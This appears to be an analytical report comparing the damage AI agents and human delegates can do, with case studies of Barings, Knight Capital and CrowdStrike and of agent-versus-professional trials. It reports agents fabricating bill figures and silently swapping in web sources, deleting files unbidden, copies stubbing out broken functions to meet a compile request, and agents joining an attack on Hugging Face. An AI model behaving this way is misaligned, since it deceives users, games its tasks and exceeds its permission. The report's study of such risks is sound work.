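# Whether current AI agents exceed human limits on speed, scale and reach

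## Why delegation has relied on human limits

Delegation means handing over a task together with the authority to carry it out. A person who delegates can prescribe every step, or can state the result wanted and leave the method to the delegate. Armies, companies and governments often leave the method to the delegate, because the person at the top seldom knows enough about local conditions to prescribe the steps well. The risk is that the delegate may choose a bad method.

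People now delegate to AI agents in the same way. An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop and uses tools, such as a command line, a web browser or a connection to a company's database, to work towards a goal over many steps. The user states the goal and the agent chooses the steps.

Delegation to people has relied on the belief, rarely stated, that a delegate who goes astray can do only limited harm before someone notices and stops them. We can call this the bounded-damage assumption. One person acts slowly, in one place, and usually needs other people to cooperate. Whether AI agents share those limits is a factual question, and answering it requires knowing what the limits were and how much they reduced harm.

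### Mission command

Armed forces have unusually detailed written rules for delegation by intent. The American version is called mission command, and the U.S. Army's doctrine manual *Mission Command* (2019) traces it to Prussia. After Napoleon beat the Prussian army at Jena in 1806, reformers concluded that officers in the field often understood a battle better than the general staff did, and that they responded to threats faster if they could decide for themselves. Helmuth von Moltke, who became chief of the general staff in 1857, promoted a method called *Auftragstaktik*, roughly "mission tactics". The commander gives a goal, the resources and a time frame, and the subordinate plans the rest.

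In the modern procedure, the commander first writes a statement of the operation's purpose and the situation that should exist at its end. This statement of intent should be short enough for soldiers two levels down to remember. Mission orders then set out the results to achieve and leave the method open. If the orders no longer fit the situation, subordinates are expected to depart from them in ways that serve the intent, and to report as soon as possible. The manual's model is Ulysses Grant's letter to William Sherman of April 1864. Grant told Sherman to break up the Confederate army facing him and damage the enemy's war resources, but left him "free to execute it in your own way". He also asked to see Sherman's plan as early as possible, and Sherman sent it within the week.

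A commander who delegates authority keeps the responsibility and has to check on subordinates. The right degree of control depends on their training, the trust they have earned and the operation. The landing phase of an air assault needs close control, while a pursuit needs much less.

Delegating means accepting some error. The U.S. Army's *Mission Command* (2012), the edition that the 2019 manual replaced, defines "prudent risk" as deliberate exposure to possible injury or loss when the commander judges that the outcome justifies it. It contrasts this with gambling, which means staking success on a single event without considering what happens to the force if that event goes badly. The Army later dropped the formal definition of prudent risk, as Small Wars Journal's *Empowering a Mission Command Climate* notes, but the 2019 manual kept the contrast and describes gambling as risking the force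 without a reasonable level of information about the outcome. Commanders should also support subordinates who make good-faith mistakes in training, so that those subordinates learn to act on their own. The 2012 manual did not extend this tolerance to repeated mistakes that come from a critical lack of judgment.

A commander can accept a risk prudently only with some idea of how large the loss could be. Doctrine emphasizes competence and trust, which mostly affect how *likely* a subordinate is to go wrong. Much of the reassurance about how *bad* the outcome could be seems to come from physical limits. The 2012 edition mentions these limits in passing, in a list of constraints on a unit: movement rates, fuel consumption and the effects of its weapons.

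### What holds a human delegate back

A person can be in only one place at a time. In July 1943, high winds scattered 3,400 American paratroopers across Sicily, far from their drop zones. They formed small groups, cut communication lines, set up roadblocks and attacked nearby enemy positions. The most exaggerated German reports put their number at ten times the true figure. The U.S. Army rightly describes the episode as a triumph of initiative. But if one of those groups had misread the situation and attacked the wrong target, the damage would have been limited to what a few men could reach on foot with what they were carrying.

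People also tire. In an artillery exercise described in *Sleep in the United States Military*, each hour of lost sleep cut soldiers' combat effectiveness by 15–25%, and those sleeping four hours a night fell to 15% of their full effectiveness. *Cognitive Framework for Aircraft Piloting*, a review of research on pilots, reports that measurable cognitive decline begins after about 18 to 21 hours awake. Fatigue is an imperfect safeguard because it also makes mistakes more likely, but it does prevent a person from repeating a mistake at full speed for days.

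The need for other people's cooperation, and the chance that they will notice something, are easier to measure in business than in war, for example in fraud by employees. *Occupational Fraud 2026*, from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, covers 2,402 cases that its members investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. The median loss was $55,000 where one person acted alone and $324,000 where three or more acted together. This may mean that accomplices increase the harm, in which case needing them limits fraud, because each one may refuse or talk. But large thefts may also simply require more people, so the figures do not prove that the extra people caused the extra loss. Tips exposed 43% of the frauds, and more than half of the tips came from employees. In 84% of cases the fraudster had shown at least one behavioural warning sign, such as refusing to take holidays.

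These delegates were dishonest, whereas mission command is mostly concerned with honest ones who make mistakes, and the data omit frauds that nobody discovered. Even so, the typical fraud ran for 12 months before detection, which suggests that visibility alone may not keep damage down. Losses were larger in frauds that ran longer. *New Report Sheds Light on Recent Fraud Trends*, a summary of the same data by the accounting firm Porte Brown, puts the median loss at $40,000 for frauds caught within six months and $1.12 million for those that lasted more than five years.

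Employers do not catch a thieving clerk quickly, but most can absorb the loss because the clerk steals slowly. Dividing the median loss of $104,000 by the median duration of 12 months gives a rough rate of less than $9,000 a month. At fifty times that rate, a year of theft would cost over $5 million.

### Terms for the comparison

In this report, speed is the number of actions one agent or person takes per hour of clock time. Scale is how many agents or people act at the same time towards the same goal. For AI agents, these are usually copies, which are running instances of a model. Many copies can run at once from the same weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Reach covers the systems, data and people that a delegate can affect, with or without permission.

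An effective action changes something in the world, such as deleting a file. An attempt that ends in an error message does not count. Time to halt is the time from the first wrong action until someone stops the delegate. In the fraud cases, it was about a year.

### Damage potential

*Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016), a report for the defence think tank Center for a New American Security, defines an autonomous system's damage potential as the harm a malfunction could cause before a human operator could correct it. Scharre distinguishes this from the probability of failure. A weapon that fails less often than a human-controlled one may still be riskier if each failure does more harm.

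A weapon's damage potential depends on the hazard of its task, the time from failure to correction, the speed of engagements, the amount of ammunition on board and the distance it can cover. Scharre compares two real anti-radar weapons. The HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes, and its operator has to launch it at a known or likely radar. The Harpy, a small drone that destroys itself on impact, can circle for over two and a half hours and selects its own target radar. If both had a fault that made them mistake friendly radars for enemy ones, the Harpy would be more dangerous because it has more time and a wider area in which to find a wrong target. A fully autonomous drone with several missiles, which was hypothetical when he wrote, could keep making the mistake until it ran out of ammunition. If the drone needed an operator's approval for each strike, the operator could refuse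 the next request.

Nominally putting a person in charge of a system does not ensure that it can be halted quickly, because the person has to notice the failure, understand it and work out the right correction. An inattentive driver in a self-driving car at highway speed in dense traffic has a steering wheel but "merely the illusion of control". A person in the loop also does not reliably prevent the first error. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down friendly aircraft twice in 11 engagements, both times with humans in the loop. After the first incident the batteries were ordered to stay on standby, but the second still happened a little over a week later. In Scharre's view, the human operators were valuable because they then regained control and prevented a mass shooting-down of friendly planes.

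He also argues that identical systems run the same software, so a flaw in one is probably a flaw in all of them, and whatever triggers a failure in one may trigger it in the rest. He therefore asks militaries to add up the potential damage from all weapons of a type that are in operation at one time. People vary much more, so although one soldier may make a terrible mistake, thousands of soldiers are very unlikely to make exactly the same mistake in the same way.

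Not all of this applies to AI agents. Scharre had in mind brittle machines that do exactly what they were programmed to do, even when it makes no sense, whereas a language model can sometimes detect that an instruction no longer fits. Copies of a language model also differ somewhat in behaviour, because each works from its own instructions and its output is partly random, so their failures tend to be similar rather than identical. But the reasoning about time, speed and shared flaws does not depend on the system being a weapon.

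### A rough accounting

Scharre lists factors but does not combine them into a formula. The formula below is this report's own way of keeping track of what each fact is relevant to, and nobody has calibrated it.

*Harm before the halt = agents × actions per agent-hour × share that take effect × harm per effective action × hours to halt, capped by the value of what is within reach.*

"Agents" here includes people. The first term is scale, the second is speed, and the last is time to halt. Reach sets the cap, much as ammunition does for a drone.

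In a hypothetical case, a clerk misunderstands an instruction and starts cancelling valid customer orders, and a supervisor notices at the end of the day. Elsewhere, 50 AI agents misunderstand the same instruction. They are far clumsier than the clerk, and someone stops them much sooner.

| | One clerk | 50 AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | 1 | 50 |
| Actions per agent-hour | 10 | 100 |
| Share that take effect | 90% | 5% |
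| Hours to halt | 8 | 2 |
| Effective actions before the halt | 72 | 500 |

The agents fail 19 times in 20 but still cancel about seven times as many orders as the clerk. Someone would have to stop them after about 17 minutes to keep them to the clerk's 72. If each cancelled order costs $100, the clerk does $7,200 of damage in a day and the agents do $50,000 in two hours. If the system holds only 300 open orders, the agents' damage stops at $30,000. All these inputs are made up, so the example isn't evidence about real agents, but it shows that a low success rate and a quick halt don't guarantee that agents will do less damage than a clerk.

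The formula is misleading in several situations. When a single action is catastrophic, such as erasing the only copy of a database, speed, scale and time to halt hardly matter, because the harm is complete before anyone could respond. Harms also vary widely in size, which a single figure for "harm per effective action" hides. In ACFE's fraud cases, the median loss was $104,000 but the average was $1,457,000, because a fifth of the cases cost $1 million or more. The terms also affect one another. For example, a delegate who does damage quickly may draw attention much sooner than one who works quietly.

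Errors can also be correlated. Suppose each of 50 clerks has a 2% chance of going astray on a given day, independently of the others. On average one clerk goes astray per day. On about a third of days none do, and all 50 practically never do so together. If 50 copies of an AI agent share a flaw that shows itself on 2% of days, the average is the same, but all of them go wrong at once on one day in fifty and none do on the other days. The formula gives the same expected harm for both offices, but only the second needs a plan for all 50 failing on the same day.

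Sceptics doubt that AI agents escape the human bound for four reasons, each of which affects part of the formula. First, agents are unreliable, which lowers the share of their actions that take effect. Second, errors compound over a long task, which lowers that share further, most of all for harm that needs many correct steps in a row. Third, inference compute, the computing power needed to run a trained model, costs money, which limits the number of agents. In the invented case, a budget for seven copies would reduce the agents' total to 70 cancelled orders, just under the clerk's. Fourth, people already have leverage through machines, money and other people's obedience, which increases both the harm a person can do per action and what lies within their reach. If the fourth argument is right, a lone clerk is too weak a benchmark.

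## What one person has done through machines and organisations

Three well-documented failures set a harder benchmark for AI agents than a clerk working alone does. In 1995 one trader's losses brought down Barings, a British merchant bank more than 230 years old. In 2012 a technician at the American brokerage Knight Capital missed one server during a software update, and the firm lost over $460 million. In 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty file that crashed about 8.5 million computers.

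### Barings, 1992–1995

Nick Leeson became general manager and head trader of Barings' futures business in Singapore in 1992. Futures are contracts to buy or sell something later at a price agreed now. Leeson's job was to profit from small price differences between the Singapore and Osaka exchanges by buying futures on one and selling them on the other. His managers considered this low-risk because every purchase had a matching sale. But he secretly made large one-sided bets on Japanese shares and bonds, and hid the losses in account 88888.

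Barings' losses grew slowly at first. Kenneth Clarke, the Chancellor of the Exchequer, told the British Parliament that they were more than £20 million by the end of 1993, more than £200 million by the end of 1994 and £827 million after the collapse on 26 February 1995 (Hansard, 1995). The cost of closing the remaining positions brought the total to £927 million, according to the Reserve Bank of Australia's *Implications of the Barings Collapse for Bank Supervisors* (1995). Barings had capital of about £350 million, so it might have survived if someone had found the losses at the end of December 1994. It lost about £600 million more in the next eight weeks, and a quarter of the gross losses came on a single day.

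Leeson could lose money at this rate without trading quickly, because once he held the positions, each fall in Japanese share prices added to the loss even if he did nothing. He had also sold options, which exposed the bank to unlimited losses. The accounting formula in the previous section fits such a case badly because it counts harm per action, and here the harm kept growing after the action.

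Leeson could hide all this because he also ran the back office, the department that processes and records trades. Separation of duties, a basic control in finance, gives trading and the back office to different people so that traders cannot falsify the records of their own trades. In August 1994 Barings' internal auditors warned of an "excessive concentration of powers" in Leeson's hands, as the Los Angeles Times (1995) reported, and recommended taking the back office away from him, but Barings did not do so.

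Leeson also depended on other people, who mostly went along. Barings in London sent him the money without checking his requests against any known trades. On paper, the bank was lending more than £300 million to clients who had put up only about £31 million in collateral. Leeson told his staff to shred one copy of each statement for account 88888 and give him the other, according to an official report quoted by The Independent. The Singapore exchange, however, queried a $100 million discrepancy in the account on 5 January 1995, and a senior official wrote to Barings six days later after getting no proper explanation, The Independent also reported. Leeson had already disappeared when officials at the Singapore subsidiary traced the problem to the account on 24 February, according to the National Library Board's *Collapse of Barings*.

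This may not have been the work of one person. Clarke told Parliament that the official inquiry, which produced the Board of Banking Supervision's *Report into the collapse of Barings Bank* (1995), could not determine whether Leeson had acted alone.

### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares. Its order router was software that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. In July 2012 Knight updated the router for a new programme at the New York Stock Exchange. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) later investigated, and its *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) traces the failure through several years of small decisions. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

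Knight meant the new code to replace a function called Power Peg, which it had stopped using in 2003 but left on its servers. Power Peg originally counted the shares it had traded and stopped when it had filled the customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the software and did not retest Power Peg. The 2012 update reused the on/off flag that had once activated Power Peg. A technician copied the new code to seven of the eight servers and missed the last one. No second technician checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check.

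When the market opened on 1 August, flagged orders reached the eighth server and activated the old function. Because the function no longer had its counter, it kept sending orders for customers whose requests it had already filled. In about 45 minutes, it turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or roughly 1,500 a second. Knight was left with about $6.65 billion of unwanted positions. Its eventual loss averaged about $10 million for every minute the fault lasted.

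From 8:01 that morning until the market opened at 9:30, Knight's internal system sent staff 97 e-mails that mentioned the error "Power Peg disabled", but staff did not usually read messages of that type. After the opening, senior employees saw large positions building up in an account with a $2 million limit. Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could block orders, and the monitoring screen did not display it.

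The engineers had no instructions on when to disconnect the router from the market, so they searched for the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, and those servers then began to run Power Peg as well.

### CrowdStrike, 19 July 2024

CrowdStrike's software runs on its customers' computers and looks for signs of attack. The company frequently sends it small configuration files that describe new threats. One file released on 19 July 2024 contained more inputs than the software could handle, which made the software read memory it should not have touched and crashed Windows. A bug in the company's checking program had let the file through. According to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), CrowdStrike released the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it 78 minutes later, at 05:27. Microsoft's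 *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines. That is an average of more than 100,000 devices for each minute the file was available.

CrowdStrike already released changes to the software itself in stages, starting with its own computers, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. Neither safeguard covered the configuration files. Adam Meyers, a CrowdStrike executive, told Congress that the company's checks had worked for a decade without such an incident (*Testimony of Adam Meyers*, 2024). CrowdStrike has since begun to release configuration files in stages too.

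Withdrawing the file prevented new crashes but did not repair the machines that had already crashed. Some could download a corrected file if they stayed online long enough after a restart. Stanford University IT warned users in *CrowdStrike Outage Affecting Windows Computers Worldwide* that this might take 15 to 20 restarts. The Congressional Research Service (2024) reported that most customers could recover by restarting. For the others, someone had to start each machine in a special mode and delete the file. Microsoft offered a tool for this, but technicians had to plug it into every affected device on a USB drive. Many disks were encrypted, and in some organisations the outage had made the keys needed to unlock them hard to reach, according to TechTarget's *BitLocker workaround may offer aid for CrowdStrike customers*.

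CrowdStrike introduced automated repairs on 22 July, three days after the crash. Its *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) reports that by 29 July the number of Windows sensors online was about 99% of what it had been before the update. That percentage includes machines that never crashed, so it does not show how many of the 8.5 million that did were still out of action. *IT Disruptions from CrowdStrike's Update* (Cho, Humphreys and colleagues, 2024) reports that Delta Air Lines had cancelled more than 5,500 flights by the time the paper was written. *Cyber Resiliency* (2024), from the US government's audit office, GAO, reports that the outage also interrupted critical hospital care.

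| | Barings | Knight Capital | CrowdStrike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | One trader's working pace | About 1,500 trades a second | Over 100,000 machines a minute |
| Scale | One trader, and staff who followed his instructions | One faulty server, then all eight | One file on about 8.5 million machines |
| Reach | Two exchanges, and funding equal to twice the bank's capital | 154 stocks, with no automatic cap on the firm's total position | Windows machines that ran a recent version and were online |
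| Time to halt | About two and a half years | 45 minutes | 78 minutes, followed by days of repair |

### The argument from human leverage

Some sceptics conclude from cases like these that the bounded-damage assumption was already false for anyone with enough access. They think an AI agent should be compared with a person who has tools and an institution. Such people exceeded the limits of their own bodies long ago.

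*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, gives the fullest statement of the underlying idea. They distinguish an AI system's capability (how well it performs tasks) from its power (its ability to change its environment). Human biology has hardly changed since ancient times, yet people can now alter the planet's climate because they have accumulated knowledge and technology. Biology therefore sets no fixed limit on human power that AI could exceed. People can also use AI to increase their power.

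A more capable AI system isn't automatically more powerful, because people decide what it can access. Narayanan and Kapoor want organisations to limit AI systems with familiar methods, such as audits, monitoring, automatic cut-offs and giving each system only the permissions it needs. Their September 2025 restatement, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, stresses that risks materialise when people deploy AI, which leaves many opportunities to intervene.

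A person can also have large effects through an organisation without using a machine. In *The Strategic Corporal* (1999), General Charles Krulak, then head of the U.S. Marine Corps, described a fictional squad leader on a humanitarian mission who has to deal with armed rival factions. Krulak expected that Marines would have to hand out aid, keep rivals apart and fight, all on the same day and within a few city blocks. With the news media watching, a corporal's decision could affect the whole operation and even his country's foreign policy, because onlookers treat what he does as an act of the United States. The example is invented, so it illustrates how a junior person can have strategic effect but not how often this happens. Krulak wanted the Marines to train corporals better and trust them more rather than restrict their freedom.

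### How well the argument holds up

The sceptics are right about the size of the harm. In early 1995 Barings' losses grew by about £300 million a month, tens of thousands of times faster than losses in the typical employee fraud described earlier. Leeson was one person working from one city, and he presumably slept at night, but these limits did not protect the bank.

Ordinary controls could have protected Barings. Leeson would have found it much harder to hide his trades if someone else had kept the records, and anyone in London who examined his requests for money should have discovered that the supporting information was meaningless. The SEC concluded that a simple double-check of the deployment could have averted Knight's losses. A staged release would probably have confined CrowdStrike's crash to the first group of machines. The damage one person can do seems to depend mainly on access,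 controls and other people's consent, and much less on biology.

Leeson is still not a sensible benchmark for every agent. We know about these three cases because the losses were enormous, whereas the median loss in the fraud data was $104,000. Few employees run both a trading desk and its back office. We should compare an agent that answers customers' e-mails with an employee who has the same permissions, and an agent that can change a company's production servers with an engineer who can also change them.

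Knight and CrowdStrike are also awkward examples for the sceptics, because in each case software carried out a person's mistake at a speed and scale no person could match. If these count as human achievements, they are also evidence of what happens when software without human limits does the work. The sceptics can fairly reply that neither case involved an AI agent, but an agent could add abilities that Knight's software lacked. Knight's router could only repeat one kind of mistake, and it could not have invented an explanation when somebody questioned its trades. Leeson could improvise and deceive, but only at a human pace. A competent enough AI agent could improvise and deceive at software speed, which would make it more dangerous than the router or Leeson with the same access. These cases don't show whether current agents are that competent.

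Narayanan and Kapoor are right that suitable controls exist, but in practice organisations often fail to install them. SEC rules already required Knight to have automatic limits on its orders. In October 2011 the firm had lost nearly $7.5 million when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data in the live market, and it fixed that system without checking whether others could send erroneous orders. In September 2024 GAO counted 528 unimplemented recommendations among the 1,624 it had made on cybersecurity since 2010.

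### Colleagues who can refuse

The main reply to the sceptics is that a person who acts through an institution needs other people to send money, approve decisions or ignore something odd, and each of them can refuse, report it or take a long time. A person who acts through copies of an AI model, or an agent that directs other agents, may not meet that resistance or delay.

Barings offers mixed evidence for this. The auditors objected, the exchange asked questions, and Hawes, a Barings official, was worried enough about the unreconciled accounts to arrange a visit to Singapore for 6 February 1995. They gave the bank several chances to stop Leeson while it was still solvent. But the need for other people's consent limited him less than one might hope. The staff with the shredder did as he told them, and seven weeks passed between the exchange's first query and the discovery of the account.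 Most of the year's net losses came in the last two of those weeks.

The need for employees' cooperation guards against harmful schemes partly because people make up their own minds. Suppose a scheme needs five employees, and each has a one in three chance of refusing. If they decide independently, all five will go along about 13% of the time. If the scheme instead needs five copies of a model that always decide alike, with the same chance of refusal, it goes ahead 67% of the time. The true gap is probably smaller, because employees influence one another and copies of a model do not behave identically.

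Something similar happened among Knight's eight servers. Seven worked correctly only because they differed from the eighth, and when engineers tried to fix the problem, they made the seven match it, so all eight malfunctioned.

Shared dispositions can also help. Developers train models to decline many harmful requests, and if that training works in a given situation, nearly every copy might refuse where some of Leeson's staff obeyed. Copies can also act differently from one another. According to METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Researchers have to measure how often copies refuse and whether they would report one another.

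The reply establishes that some of the controls the sceptics rely on consisted of people, and that a company can lose those controls without noticing when it replaces the people with agents. It does not prove that agents are more dangerous than people with leverage. The company could keep a person at the important steps, which would be slower, or use a different model as the checker. If a bank instead let one copy of a model trade and a second copy run the back office, it would have the separation of duties that Barings lacked, but perhaps only on its organisation chart. The second copy would protect the bank only if it noticed what the first was doing and told someone with the authority to stop it.

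## Agents and professionals on the same work

Knight's router sent orders far faster than any person could, but it could do only one job. AI agents can attempt many kinds of work, and several research teams have given agents and professionals the same tasks. Their results mix two quantities that people loosely call speed. Clock speed is how quickly an agent produces work, even if none of it is ever acceptable. Speed to an acceptable result is how quickly the agent produces work that someone competent to judge it accepts, counting the time spent on failed attempts, checking and repairs.

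### Office tasks

*How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2025) compared AI agents with professionals on 16 ordinary computer tasks in data analysis, engineering, computation, writing and design, such as checking attendance records or drawing a logo. Three experienced freelancers, hired for the study, attempted each task, as did four agent set-ups: ChatGPT Agent, Manus, and the open-source OpenHands with two different models. A program scored each attempt at several checkpoints.

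On tasks that both people and agents completed successfully, the agents took 88.3% less time. The freelancers charged $24.79 per task on average, while OpenHands cost $0.94 or $2.39 depending on the model. But the agents' success rates were 32.5–49.5% lower, and some of their failures were hard to spot. One agent could not extract the figures from images of bills, so it made up plausible ones and put them in a spreadsheet without mentioning it. Another had trouble reading company reports the user had supplied, so it used reports from the web instead.

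The 88.3% figure covers only successful attempts, so it leaves out what the failures cost. Suppose a person checks the agent's work and redoes the task whenever the agent has failed:

*Average time = agent's time + checking time + chance of failure × person's time*

A task might take a person 100 minutes and an agent 12, with the agent succeeding half the time and the person redoing the work when it fails. If checking takes 10 minutes, the average is 12 + 10 + 50 = 72 minutes, so the agent makes the job about 1.4 times as fast rather than eight. If checking takes 40 minutes, the average is 102 minutes, which is longer than the person would take alone. If a program can check the result instantly and the agent tries again after each failure, the average drops to 24 minutes, provided that every attempt has the same even chance of success.

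The success rate and checking times are invented, but some of the freelancers had the same problem. All of them could use AI tools, and those who handed over whole tasks took 17.7% longer than those who used no AI, partly because they had to verify and debug the output. Those who used AI for single steps finished 24.3% faster. Wang and colleagues caution that the people who handed over whole tasks may also have been less expert.

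Trying again works less well than assumed in the 24-minute example. For *APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026), investment bankers, management consultants and corporate lawyers wrote 480 tasks that would take an experienced professional an hour or two. Eight agents each attempted every task eight times. GPT-5.2 met all the requirements in 23% of attempts. If its chance of success had been 23% on every attempt at every task, it would have solved 88% of the tasks at least once in eight tries. It solved 40%, presumably because many of the tasks were beyond it however often it tried. It got only 11% right all eight times. These models date from around the start of 2026 and developers have since replaced them, so the scores are weak evidence about today's agents. But anyone who relies on repeated attempts still needs a way to tell which attempt was right.

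Vidgen and colleagues also found that agents deleted files in 36 of 30,720 runs, or about one in 850, although no task asked for a deletion. At that rate, a person using an agent a few times a week might not see this happen for years, while a company running 30,000 such tasks a month would see it about once a day.

### A live network

Companies and universities hire penetration testers to find weaknesses in their computer systems before criminals do. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) compares ten of these professionals with several agents on the computer science networks of a large university, which have about 8,000 machines. The researchers built one of the agents, ARTEMIS, in which a supervising model assigns jobs to sub-agents and a module checks each finding before submission.

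The professionals received $2,000 each for about ten hours of work, and the researchers counted only ARTEMIS's first ten hours. They scored each valid finding for its severity and technical difficulty. Fifteen entries found something:

| | Rank | Findings submitted | Share valid | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best professional | 1 | 13 | 100% | 111.4 |
| ARTEMIS with a mix of models | 2 | 11 | 82% | 95.2 |
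| Second-best professional | 3 | 8 | 100% | 90.0 |
| ARTEMIS with GPT-5 | 7 | 11 | 55% | 53.2 |
| Codex (OpenAI's coding agent) with GPT-5 | 11 | 7 | 57% | 38.6 |
| Lowest-ranked professional | 13 | 3 | 100% | 25.4 |

The better version of ARTEMIS beat nine of the ten professionals, but it wasn't dramatically faster. It made nine valid findings in ten hours, while the professionals averaged about seven and two of them made 13. Eight of the ten professionals submitted no false findings. Codex was quick, stopping after less than 20 minutes, but it did worse than most of the professionals.

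Lin and colleagues contrast $18 an hour for "certain ARTEMIS variants" with $60 for a professional. But the $18 version came seventh and was wrong almost half the time. The version that came second cost $59 an hour, about the same as the average American penetration tester's salary.

ARTEMIS benefited from working on several leads at once. It usually ran about three sub-agents at a time, and at most eight. One professional noticed a vulnerable server and never returned to it, whereas ARTEMIS sent a sub-agent to investigate as soon as a scan turned up something interesting. Its main weakness was moving on too early. Eight of the ten people found a serious flaw in a system that they controlled through a graphical interface. ARTEMIS struggled with the interface and reported only minor faults in that system. It also mistook failed logins for successful ones. When the researchers later gave it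 hints about four flaws that people had found but it hadn't, it found all four, so it seems to have had the technical skill but missed where to apply it.

The university's IT staff knew about the test and let through actions they would normally have blocked, so the trial is weak evidence of whether an agent could avoid detection. Ten hours is also short for a job that usually takes a week or two. With so few entrants, the exact ranks could easily have been different. ARTEMIS used 2025 models, so current agents can probably do better.

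The trial is also relevant to the hope that copies of a model will refuse harmful work that human staff might carry out. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, refused the task, but ARTEMIS met no refusals while running on the same underlying model. The university had authorised the test, so a refusal wasn't needed. Still, whether the model cooperated evidently depended on the software and instructions around it, so a company can't assume that a model that refuses a job in one product will refuse it in another.

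### The Bun port

The most striking example of speed so far is the conversion of Bun, a popular tool for running JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig to Rust. Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, wanted to switch because Rust's rules prevent many of the memory errors that had been causing crashes. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) reports that he converted 535,496 lines of code in 11 days in May 2026 with a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. The work would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices.

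Sumner thinks three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year. If he is right, the port was about 33 times as fast. No human team did the same port for comparison, and Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025. But even if he overestimated the human time by a factor of five, the port would still have been more than six times as fast.

He used about 50 automated workflows. In a typical one, one copy of Claude wrote or repaired a piece of code, two others looked for faults without seeing the first copy's reasoning, and another applied their corrections. At the peak, about 64 copies ran at once and together wrote roughly 1,300 lines a minute, or about 20 per copy, a pace no programmer could keep up for long.

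According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, the first full draft took about two days, but at that point, Sumner says, "Absolutely none of it worked yet." Most of the remaining time went on fixing about 16,000 compile errors and then failing tests. Sumner merged the new version into the main codebase on day 11 but did not yet trust it enough to release it. Claude Code, which runs on Bun, switched to the Rust version on 17 June, about six weeks after the port began. Willison (2026), a software developer, confirmed the switch by finding the names of Bun's Rust files in his copy of Claude Code. In early July, other Bun users could get the Rust version only as a preview. The port therefore took two days, 11 days or more than six weeks, depending on what counts as finished, and was very fast by any of these definitions.

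#### What the tests supplied

Bun already had a test suite with more than a million checks. Sumner's team had written it in TypeScript, so it could test the Rust version without changes. Each failed test gave the agents a specific problem to fix, and they could rerun the test to see whether their fix had worked. In the two days after the first full run, the number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23. The old code completely described what the new code should do, so the agents never had to decide what was worth building.

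The tests were good, but they missed some regressions, meaning things that worked before the port and no longer did. Sumner has found 19 and fixed them all. Many came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In one case, an instruction inside a debugging check ran in test builds but was missing from the released program.

#### What the engineer supplied

Sumner chose the language, decided to convert everything at once, and spent about three hours working out with Claude how to translate common patterns. He tried the method on three files before applying it to all 1,448. He then watched the workflows for most of the 11 days. When something went wrong, he usually changed the agents' instructions rather than the code.

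Two minutes into the full run, copies of Claude began to issue commands that set aside or discarded one another's unfinished work, so Sumner banned those commands. Later he asked for all parts of the program to compile, and Claude replaced functions that had errors with empty placeholders, which met the literal request but would have ruined the program. Sumner told the reviewing copies to reject such workarounds, and a few hours later the workarounds had stopped. Many agents had misread the same instruction, but this did no harm because the code was not yet in use and an expert with the authority to intervene was reading the output.

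### Open research questions

Research has no equivalent of Bun's test suite. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two AI papers and gave each to an agent that used Claude Opus 4.8. One question was how far developers can control the personas that a language model adopts. The other was how to detect when the data given to a certain kind of model has changed in character. The papers were still unpublished, so the agents could not look up the answers.

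Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, paid access to graphics processors for experiments, and the open web. One of the original paper's authors then reviewed the agent's paper as if for a leading conference. Both reviewers rejected the work, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents did all the engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments, repaired faulty computing environments and produced fully formatted papers. The researchers stepped in only to fix a bug in the agent software, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing. When asked before the experiment, nine of the eleven collaborators who answered expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors, but this did not happen.

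The agents lacked judgment about what to do next. The agent working on personas planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours. The other dropped six approaches within 14 hours and then wrote a paper arguing that the detector could not exist. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called this "a huge leap" from a few failed attempts. The agents' AI reviewers raised many of the objections that the human experts raised later, but the agents responded by adding caveats and making smaller claims, and never started again with a better design. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

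Kirgis and colleagues doubt that extra time would have helped. An agent can edit a paper hundreds of times in a few hours, and these agents used that speed to polish projects they should have abandoned. A rerun of the second question with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed in similar ways, although that agent used up its $3,000 in just over two days.

Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach. The core team, which includes Narayanan and Kapoor, acknowledges that some of its members are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively. These are reasons for caution, but I would be surprised if bias explained the whole result, because both papers also exceeded the conference's page limit, which alone would have disqualified them.

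The contrast with Bun may partly reflect the difference in models, because Sumner had a stronger one. Anthropic had limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research, so Kirgis and colleagues could not test it properly. But many of the same researchers had earlier found that an agent using Claude Opus 4.6, an older model than the one they used here, could build and publish an iPhone app by itself. This suggests the kind of work matters as well as the model.

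### Waiting for people

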